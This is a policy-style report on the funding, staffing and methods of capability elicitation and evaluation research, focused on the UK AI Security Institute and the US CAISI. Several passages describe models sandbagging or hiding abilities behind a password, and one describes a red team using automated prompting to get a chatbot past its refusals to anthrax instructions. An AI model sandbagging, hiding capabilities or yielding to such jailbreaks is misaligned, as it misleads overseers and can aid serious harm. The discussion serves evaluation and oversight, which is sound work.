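# Who funds and employs capability elicitation and evaluation research for advanced AI

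## What elicitation research is and how its money and staff can be counted

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Governments and AI companies test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score means little if the testers gave the model a clumsy prompt, no tools and a single try. Government institutes, independent testing organisations and AI companies employ people to do elicitation, and taxpayers, philanthropic foundations and the companies pay for it. Almost none of these organisations publishes spending or staff figures for elicitation alone, so any estimate has to start from larger totals and account for what they include.

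Elicitation research exists because a trained model may have abilities that a plain question doesn't bring out. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes elicitation experiments as attempts to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also calls the work "part science, part craft", since current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Under-elicitation means testing a model so weakly that the result understates what it can do, as happens when testers stop too early. A score can also be too low because of sandbagging, in which the model performs below its ability on a test, either on purpose or because somebody trained it to.

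### Elicitation and the work around it

Elicitation is one part of a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, defined the related terms in a call for evaluation proposals due in April 2025. A task is a single problem, a benchmark is a standard set of tasks for repeated use, and an evaluation is the whole process of measurement, including the test conditions and how testers report results. Benchmark builders write the problems and scoring rules, while testers run a new model through many benchmarks and write up the results. An elicitation researcher takes the problems as given and changes how the model receives the task, what tools it has and how long it may try. In a small organisation, one person may do all three jobs.

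Red-teaming is harder to separate from elicitation research. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a systematic search, by dedicated people or teams, for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes it from capability evaluation by how adversarial it is in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. In practice, the two overlap when a model refuses a task. A model that declines to write attack code will fail a hacking test however skilled it is, and METR (2024), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tells evaluators in its elicitation guidelines to treat ethical refusals as a problem to fix before trusting the score. A red team would report a way past a refusal as a finding, while an elicitation researcher would use it to measure capability, so the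 hours spent on it could be counted under either heading.

Tests of tendency measure what a model does when it could do several things. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, lists offensive cyber skill and long-horizon planning under "capabilities", and lawlessness or a tendency to deceive under "propensities". The chapter uses "elicitation" for both, as does much of the field, so a team with "evaluations" in its name may spend much of its time on questions unrelated to the upper limit of a model's ability.

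### The techniques, roughly in order of cost

Writing better prompts takes little beyond staff time. AI Security Institute researchers use prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or break a task into parts. Anthropic reported revising its prompts after analysing failed attempts in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight AI companies disclosed about their testing.

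Building tools and scaffolds takes engineers. A scaffold is software that lets a model act in steps by running the model's command on a computer, returning the output and prompting for the next step. METR's minimum scaffold gives the model room to reason before acting, a command line, and some way to handle tasks that involve more text than it can take in at once. More elaborate versions add a web browser, or several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers.

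Repeated attempts multiply the computing bill, but they also raise the chance of success. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. OpenAI counted success within twelve attempts in some of its hacking tests of GPT-5, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests, as the Future of Life Institute found. The right figure for a risk assessment depends on the attacker, and is 72 per cent for one who can tolerate eleven failures and recognise a success.

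Evaluators can also use computing time for longer attempts instead of more attempts. On machine-learning research tasks, Google DeepMind reported budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, which come to about 32 hours each. A model that needs an hour to start making progress on a problem would do well only in the two-hour runs.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, usually costs the most. It requires data, computing power and access that developers do not give to every outside tester. The gains can be large. Open Philanthropy cites a study in which fine-tuning GPT-4 raised its score by 26 percentage points, while changes to the agent software produced no statistically significant improvement. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, made a more controlled comparison by training models to hide an ability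 unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to recover the ability without it. Fine-tuning worked best, while putting a few solved examples in the prompt or writing the opening of the answer for the model worked moderately well. Directly changing the model's internal activations did not work.

Even fine-tuning may not reveal a model's best performance. The essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* raises the possibility that a model performs best with strategies no human would use, in which case training it to imitate human solutions would not elicit them. The training might also need more examples than anyone has.

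Much of the labour is reading failures and deciding how to handle them. Under the METR guidelines, evaluators first practise on a development set of tasks and sort the failures they find. "Spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, don't reflect the model's ability, and evaluators fix them even during the final test. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix; evaluators try to reduce them during practice but leave any that remain in the final result. Other failures involve trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task causes trouble on another. Finally, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. They still give a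 fair picture of how staff spend their hours, hardly any of which would be listed in a budget as "elicitation".

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described any elicitation techniques. It recorded none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done elicitation work without describing it, but outsiders have no disclosed work to count.

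### How two settings changed a score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of how test setup can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, and the score compares a model's performance with a human baseline for efficient play. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the benchmark's official harness, the software that connects model and game. OpenAI staff read the records of play and found two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the staff kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with a running summary, the same model scored 38.3 per cent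 and produced a sixth as much text.

The developer was testing its own product and had an obvious interest in the higher number, and the published result does not separate the effects of the two settings. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a check by ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, which tested this newer OpenAI model in September 2026 on games it does not fully publish. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with one that used the developer's features for retaining reasoning and compressing history. At low effort the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

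ARC Prize does not regard the lower figures as errors. It keeps its standard harness plain so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it will go on publishing both results. But the higher figure is the relevant one for judging what a model can do. It also cost less to produce. The run at maximum effort cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $17,332 with the other. In both cases the scarce input was people who knew which settings mattered, and a budget that lists only computing costs would leave them out.

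### Why weak elicitation undermines a safety claim

The inability argument is that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even when testers have fully brought out its abilities. Clymer and colleagues (2024) lay out the steps in *Safety Cases*. A red team works out how users, or the system itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those plans could also do. Testers fine-tune the system on the proxy tasks, and it still fails. Concluding that the system is not dangerous also requires the premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the system has it. Without that premise, nobody can tell from the score whether the system lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. A success does show that the system has the ability, provided that it had not memorised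 the answer.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes developers as relying mainly on this argument from inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that they will need other arguments, such as ones about safeguards, once their systems cross thresholds of dangerous capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that existing tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

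Regulators and companies have responded by writing elicitation into their rules. The European Commission chapter commits its signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and to be at least as capable at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar policy from one company, under which the resources for elicitation should be extrapolated to those of the relevant threat actors. The assessors gave the company 75 per cent on this criterion and noted that it could have specified, among other things, how much computing power it used for fine-tuning, which anyone estimating the cost of the work would also want to know.

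### Three ways to count

This report counts staff and money in three ways to avoid mixing totals that cover different work. The narrow count covers elicitation methods only. The middle count covers all capability evaluation, including benchmark building and test campaigns. The wide count covers the whole organisation.

A hypothetical institute has 100 technical staff, of whom 60 work on capability evaluation, including 10 on elicitation methods. It has 10 people on the narrow count, 60 on the middle count and 100 on the wide count, or more if the wide count includes lawyers and administrators. All three figures are accurate, but it would be a mistake to compare this institute's wide count of 100 with another organisation's narrow count of 10 and conclude that the institute does ten times as much.

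The narrow count also has a weakness, because it misses elicitation work done by people whose job titles don't mention it. If each of the institute's other 50 evaluators spends a fifth of the week improving prompts and repairing scaffolds, their combined elicitation work equals that of ten more full-time staff. For most organisations, then, the true amount of elicitation work lies somewhere between the narrow count and the middle count.

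The middle count has no clear outer boundary. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic records that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent disclosed whether reasoning was switched on or off. A count that included everyone who wrote these records would mostly measure applied research that has little to do with the limits of what advanced systems can do. Headcount is a poor proxy for money here too, because evaluations differ greatly in the resources they use (Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025).

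Counting publications does not solve the problem. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts evaluation research under twelve headings, including "capability evals" (34 papers) and "various redteams" (57 papers), but has no heading for elicitation methods. Some of the work may never be published. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

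### Commitments, appropriations and double counting

Funders tend to announce grants as totals rather than yearly amounts. Open Philanthropy expected the grants in its evaluation call to range from $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. A $5 million grant over two years comes to $2.5 million a year. Counting the full grant in the year it was announced doubles that year's spending and leaves nothing for the next. Another easy mistake is adding a grant to the recipient's budget, which counts the same money twice.

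For government money, outlays are a better guide than appropriations to how much work an institute could have done. An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend and shows what it intended, while an outlay is money that has been paid out. For example, a new institute with a $10 million appropriation that takes nine months to hire its staff might pay out $4 million in its first year. The rest could lapse or carry over, depending on the rules.

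In-kind support is help other than money, such as free model access or computing credits. Under the European Commission chapter, companies are to give independent outside evaluators adequate access to their models, computing budgets, engineering support and time (at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations). An evaluator who receives all this free can run expensive tests on a small declared budget. Adding the credits at list price corrects for that, but it probably overstates what they cost the company, and it creates another double count if the company has already included them in its own safety spending.

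People can also be counted twice. A researcher who examines a model's internal computations for signs of sandbagging is doing both interpretability (the study of how those computations produce behaviour) and evaluation, so a survey of either area could reasonably count them in full. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes sandbagging in its description of "AI deception evals" and also gives it a separate entry. The usual remedy is to count in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year, or several part-time people adding up to that. The researcher is then divided between the two areas according to how they spend their time, for example as half an FTE in each. This works only where an employer records how its staff divide their time and is willing to publish those records.

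## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government, before and after companies release them, and researches ways to make them safer. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes it as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind and says its work has become a model for other governments. The institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on agreements with AI companies to test models before release.

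The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's department dealt with bias through other programmes, so the institute's totals don't include their cost.

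### From a £100 million taskforce to £66 million a year

The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government gave an initial £100 million in 2023. Its next large settlement came in the Treasury's June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years and allotted the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. The institute was then a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

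The £240 million comes to £80 million a year if it covers three years from 2026–27, or £60 million a year if it covers four. According to DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum explaining the department's budget to Parliament, the review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. Either period is possible because DSIT counts research and development as capital spending.

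The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, which falls between the two. At that rate, £240 million would last about three years and eight months, so the figures are compatible, although the institute's budget may vary from year to year.

In May 2026, The New York Times put government funding for the institute at £360 million, without giving years or a breakdown. That total is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The taskforce's £100 million and the Spending Review's £240 million add up to £340 million, or £406 million with the £66 million for 2025–26. It is probably a coincidence that the Spending Review's £240 million and another £120 million that the Treasury announced for the institute in October 2026 add up to exactly £360 million, because the newspaper published its figure five months earlier.

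The £66 million figure is safer for comparisons with other organisations because it covers a single year. The New York Times gives its £360 million figure alongside the roughly $10 million that the American centre will receive this year. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, so the British budget is about nine times the American one, rather than 48 times, as the newspaper's figures might suggest.

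All these figures are budgets rather than actual spending, and the main spending tables in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) have no line for the institute. The department's estimates put AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband and other digital programmes. DSIT spent £198 million under that heading in 2025–26, excluding its separate public bodies. If the institute spent its whole £66 million budget, all under that heading, it accounted for a third of the total. DSIT planned to spend £608 million under the heading in 2026–27, so an outsider could not have detected a change of even £20 million or £30 million in the institute's spending.

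The institute may also have spent less than its budget. DSIT's AI Group underspent its capital budget by £21.3 million in 2025–26 because of a supercomputer project, although nothing in the accounts links this to the institute.

The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in the national AI Research Resource and supercomputing programme. Many British researchers share these facilities, so only the computing hours the institute uses would count as in-kind support for it.

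### How many people work there

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and DSIT gives the same figure in its accounts. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so The New York Times's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably covers only the technical staff. An older figure of about 30 technical staff dates from the institute's first year.

The institute must employ more than 100 people in all, but it doesn't publish a total. It would employ about 125 if it had one person in policy or operations for every four technical staff, and about 150 if it had one for every two. Either is a reasonable guess for the wide count, and the difference matters little for elicitation because technical staff do nearly all of that work.

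Some of the people who contribute to the institute's evaluations are employed by other organisations. Kyle wrote that its staff work closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess what advanced models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. They also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. A chemist at the defence laboratory who spends a month checking a model's answers would not be counted among the institute's staff.

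### What the technical staff work on

The institute gives seven examples of its research areas, without staff numbers:

- Cyber misuse covers how much AI systems can help with cyber-attacks.
- Autonomy covers whether they can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade control.
- Safeguards covers how well a model's safety and security features prevent misuse.
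- Control covers ways of overseeing a system that may be somewhat misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departs from what its developers intended.
- Alignment covers how reliably systems behave as intended.
- Human influence covers the use of AI to change people's views or reduce their autonomy.
- Societal resilience covers how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors.

Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. DSIT mentions chemistry and biology alongside cyber in its description of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which reviews what the most advanced systems can do. Other staff build evaluation tools, including Inspect, free testing software that outside researchers also use. The institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is similar methods work.

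In May 2026, The New York Times watched four members of the institute's red team try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, but it eventually gave a list of materials and a step-by-step method after the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team reports such weaknesses to the companies, which try to fix them and send the result back.

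The team's hours belong mainly under red-teaming, although a capability evaluation of the same model would have needed some of the same work.

Dividing 100 technical staff equally among the ten areas above (the seven on the institute's list, criminal misuse, chemistry and biology, and evaluation tools and methods) gives a rough estimate of ten people per area. Four areas clearly involve capability evaluation: cyber misuse, autonomy, chemistry and biology, and tools and methods. Human influence and criminal misuse probably combine capability tests with other research, so the lower estimate excludes them and the higher one includes them in full.

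| Type of work | Basis of the estimate | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| All capability evaluation (middle count) | Four to six areas of ten people | 40–60 |
| Elicitation | A fifth of those people's time | 8–12 |
| Evaluation science and tools | One area, already inside the middle count | 10 |
| Red-teaming and mitigations | Safeguards and control | 20 |
| Sandbagging and awareness of being tested | A quarter of the time of control and alignment staff | 5 |

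The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

The first weak point is the assumption that staff are split equally across areas, since the institute may well have more people on cyber than on societal resilience. The middle count is not very sensitive to this assumption. If cyber misuse had 20 people and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80, the range would move from 40–60 to about 47–64.

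The elicitation row depends much more on its assumption, a guess that evaluators spend a fifth of their time on elicitation. The share would be higher for evaluators who spend many of their days reading failed runs and repairing the test setup. If it is half, the estimate rises to between 20 and 30 full-time equivalents. The number of people who work only on elicitation methods is probably lower than the table's 8 to 12.

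The sandbagging row is the least certain. The New York Times reports that the institute studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour, but the number of people involved could be anywhere from two to fifteen.

If spending is proportional to the number of technical staff in each area, capability evaluation accounts for £26–40 million of the £66 million, and elicitation for £5–8 million. These estimates include a proportionate share of management and office costs. They could be too low, because long tests of advanced models use a lot of computing power, while some of the institute's other research needs little.

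### Pay and recruitment

The institute's staff, other than senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is generous by civil service standards. DSIT spent £283 million on 3,578 permanent staff in its core department in 2025–26, an average of about £79,000 each, including all employment costs.

AI companies pay far more than the institute does. Many of the institute's staff have given up pay packages worth millions of dollars, The New York Times reports, and some describe the job as a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the red team, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. People who are early in their careers or have already earned enough elsewhere sacrifice less by making that choice.

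Shares can matter more than salary. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may soon be worth $900 billion. An engineer leaving an AI company for the institute could also have to sell shares and miss later gains, though on a smaller scale.

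Staff who join the institute for a limited time take much of their practical knowledge with them when they leave. Elicitation depends heavily on such knowledge, for example of which settings limit a particular model's performance. High turnover would therefore make a team of ten less productive than its headcount suggests. The institute does not publish a turnover rate, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem is.

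The pay ceiling also helps to show how much of the £66 million is left after staff costs. One hundred technical staff on the maximum salary would cost £14.5 million a year. Pension and national insurance contributions might add two-fifths, for a total of about £20 million. Another 50 people in policy and operations, at DSIT's average cost, would add £4 million. That leaves more than £40 million for computing, contractors, equipment, grants and overheads. Most staff earn less than the maximum, so the remainder could be larger, but senior leaders' pay and any technical staff beyond the first hundred would reduce it.

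### What a larger test budget buys

Computing is an obvious use for that money. In July 2026 the institute published a research briefing on how the budget for a cyber test affects its result. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute argued that testers and readers should always interpret a model's measured cyber risk in light of the test's computing budget. Lower-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, which could distort their decisions about its risk, its economic value and whether to release it. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

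A test result can reflect the tester's computing budget more than the model's skill. For example, one of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Suppose that a model makes no mistakes and needs the same amount of computing for every step. If the budget covers only 20 steps, the run stops there and the tester records an unfinished attack, even though the same model would complete it with a budget for 32.

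Mistakes make the effect stronger. A hypothetical model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time has about a 3 per cent chance (0.9³²) of completing all 32 steps if it gets one try at each. If it can retry each failed step once, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing each step rises to 99 per cent and its chance of finishing rises to about 72 per cent (0.99³²). On average, it would need only about three extra tries over the whole attack, so a small increase in the budget could change a tester's conclusion from "almost never" to "usually".

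This example assumes that the model detects failed steps and that failures do no lasting damage. On a defended network, a failed step might raise an alarm and end the attack. More compute would also not help a model that lacked necessary knowledge and could not work it out.

Testers also have to pay for repeated runs. If a model completes the attack in 30 per cent of runs, a tester who can afford only three runs has about a 34 per cent chance of seeing no success, compared with about 3 per cent for a tester who can afford ten.

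A bigger budget isn't always more realistic, though, since attackers differ in what they can afford. Reporting results at several budgets would account for this and show whether performance was still improving at the largest one. If it was, even the highest score would be a lower bound.

The cost of each test limits how many an institute with a fixed budget can run. DSIT reports that the institute's staff have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Longer runs and more repetitions on each model would mean testing fewer models or fewer kinds of risk, unless the budget grew or companies supplied free computing.

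Funding doesn't determine what kind of access testers get. The New York Times reports that the AI Security Institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details. Even then, the institute's staff would need a company's permission and technical help to fine-tune that company's model.

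### Grants and the Challenge Fund

The institute also funds outside researchers. In March 2025 it opened the £5 million Challenge Fund, its first grant programme under its new name, offering up to £200,000 per project. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. The institute was to judge proposals on their potential impact, prioritise work that would not happen without its support, and announce the successful projects within 12 weeks.

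The fund would pay for 25 projects if each received the maximum grant of £200,000. A grant of that size is roughly what the institute would spend in a year on one person at the top of its ordinary pay scale, including pension and national insurance contributions. The whole fund would therefore pay for about 25 person-years of work at that rate, or more where researchers cost less.

Little of this is likely to be elicitation. The government asked for research on protecting critical systems such as energy grids and financial markets, preventing misuse, keeping humans in control of autonomous systems, and strengthening society against new threats. A project on misuse could include drawing out a model's dangerous abilities to test a safeguard. But the fund's stated aim was to find solutions, and the announcement doesn't mention elicitation or capability measurement as subjects in their own right.

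The institute reports a total of more than £15 million for grants. It also leads the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research into making AI systems act as intended, according to Narayan's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sums cannot be added to the institute's £66 million a year, because some of the grant money may come out of that budget, other consortium members contribute to the £27 million, and the grants run over different periods.

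### After the department closed

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the minister Ruth Anderson told the House of Lords (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Among DSIT's other units, the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, joined a new business and science department, and the Government Digital Service joined the culture department.

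Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, worried that the change would slow the institute down. He estimated that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of the most advanced models. Anderson confirmed that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, would keep its £9.22 billion budget, but Computer Weekly records no similar promise about the institute's funding. She pointed instead to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet.

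The move could bring the institute closer to the people who act on its findings. It also makes the institute's spending harder to track, because comparing figures from before and after July 2026 will require the accounts of two departments, and DSIT's tables did not list that spending separately.

Three months later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. This was about a fifth of a package worth around £600 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

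The Treasury did not say which years the £120 million covers, although it did for some smaller items in the same announcement. Spread over the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to about £106 million, if the existing £66 million continued. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year. Either way, the institute could probably spend the money on computing sooner than on staff, given the limits on what it can pay them.

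The institute's access to the most advanced American models had depended on the US government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During such a block, staff can still improve their methods on older or openly available models, but they cannot test the newest ones, even with a larger budget.

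Narayan also gave the institute a role in developing ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, alongside the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre. That work may need the same specialists who run cyber evaluations. If they spend much of their time on incidents, the institute could grow without a proportional increase in capability testing.

Two items in the October announcements are for other bodies and are not part of the institute's total. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free model use for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will detect and monitor biological threats.

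## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the CAISI name and a mandate that put more weight on national security and foreign AI. By October 2026, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like its British counterpart, it cannot compel AI companies to act on its findings.

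### Ten million dollars and a loan

For the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million to expand that work through the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes this requirement from the statement that accompanied the spending bill. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less. The remaining $45 million or more was for AI work elsewhere in NIST, and some of it may have funded evaluation research that a count of the centre's staff would miss.

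The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the loan equally between 2025 and 2026 and so puts the centre's 2026 budget at $15 million. The government had designated the loan for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, developing good practice and doing related technical research. This purpose is narrower than the centre's full mandate and closer to capability evaluation. But the loan is not regular income, and any repayment would leave the government with less to spend later.

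The loan probably explains why journalists disagree about the funding gap between the centre and the British institute. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding. The British budget of about $88 million is 8.8 times a centre budget of $10 million and 5.9 times one of $15 million.

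### The 2027 request

The Trump administration asked Congress to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials. The money would let the centre lead American testing of commercial AI systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. It would also pay for analysing advanced Chinese models and assessing overall progress in AI.

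IFP puts the request at $27 million, with an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. Neither source explains the $1 million difference, or why the base is $1 million higher than the 2026 appropriation. The expiry of the loan matters more, because the request is about two and a half times the $11 million base but less than twice the $15 million the centre had in 2026 with the loan.

The administration requested this increase while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. If the centre's money comes from this total, a large increase for it would mean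 deeper cuts to other NIST programmes.

The $28 million remains a request until Congress passes a final bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The text covering Commerce and NIST, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was a draft that the committee could still amend. In November the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

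A separate bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the centre a permanent basis in law. The House science committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which is less than the administration requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

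Obernolte thinks the centre needs far more than his bill would authorise. He proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte said at a July hearing that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year".

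When questioned, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the centre could use more resources but gave no figure. He was concerned about recruitment, because people who can test advanced models can earn much more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase some staff at the British institute also use about their own jobs.

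Groups outside Congress also support more funding. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent House appropriators a letter asking them to raise both the $55 million and the $10 million, without proposing a new total (ARI, 2026). The letter's 25 co-signatories included IFP, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday.

### Rebuilding IFP's $84 million estimate

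IFP proposed a budget for the centre, based on the cost of the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement gave it. It estimated that an "equipped" centre able to do them all would need $84 million a year, and a "limited" one $26 million. IFP spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies, including the British institute.

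The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives $351,360, or about $350,000 per person. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, in which internal operating costs were 1.78 times salaries. IFP uses the same salary for everyone and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff.

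IFP divides the work into four streams. The last column below shows how many people each stream would employ if all its funding went to staff at $350,000 per person.

| Workstream | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
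| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

IFP then adds 10 per cent for other overheads, bringing the $52 million to $57.2 million. Contracting and grants add 10 per cent of that sum, or $5.7 million, and computing adds 8 per cent, or $4.6 million. The result is $67.5 million, $16.5 million less than IFP's total.

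Support staff may account for most of the gap. IFP says the centre also needs one person in leadership, operations or briefings for every six to ten technical staff, so 149 technical staff would need 15 to 25 support staff. Adding them, with their share of overheads, contracting and computing, raises the total to between $74 million and $79 million.

That still leaves $5–10 million unexplained. To reach $84 million by this method, the centre would need about 185 staff, including 36 in support roles, or one for every four technical staff. IFP gives the figure as "up to $84M" and lists the individual costs in a separate spreadsheet, but the total cannot be derived from the percentages and ratios in its report alone. The plan probably implies a staff of 165 to 185 people.

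Each person in the estimate costs about $454,000, including overheads, contracting and computing. At that rate, the $26 million version would employ about 57 people. They would run core tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and hidden backdoors. They would also set basic standards, track AI use abroad and meet with industry twice a year. They could not run hackathons to find new ideas, work with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, or do much to help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect.

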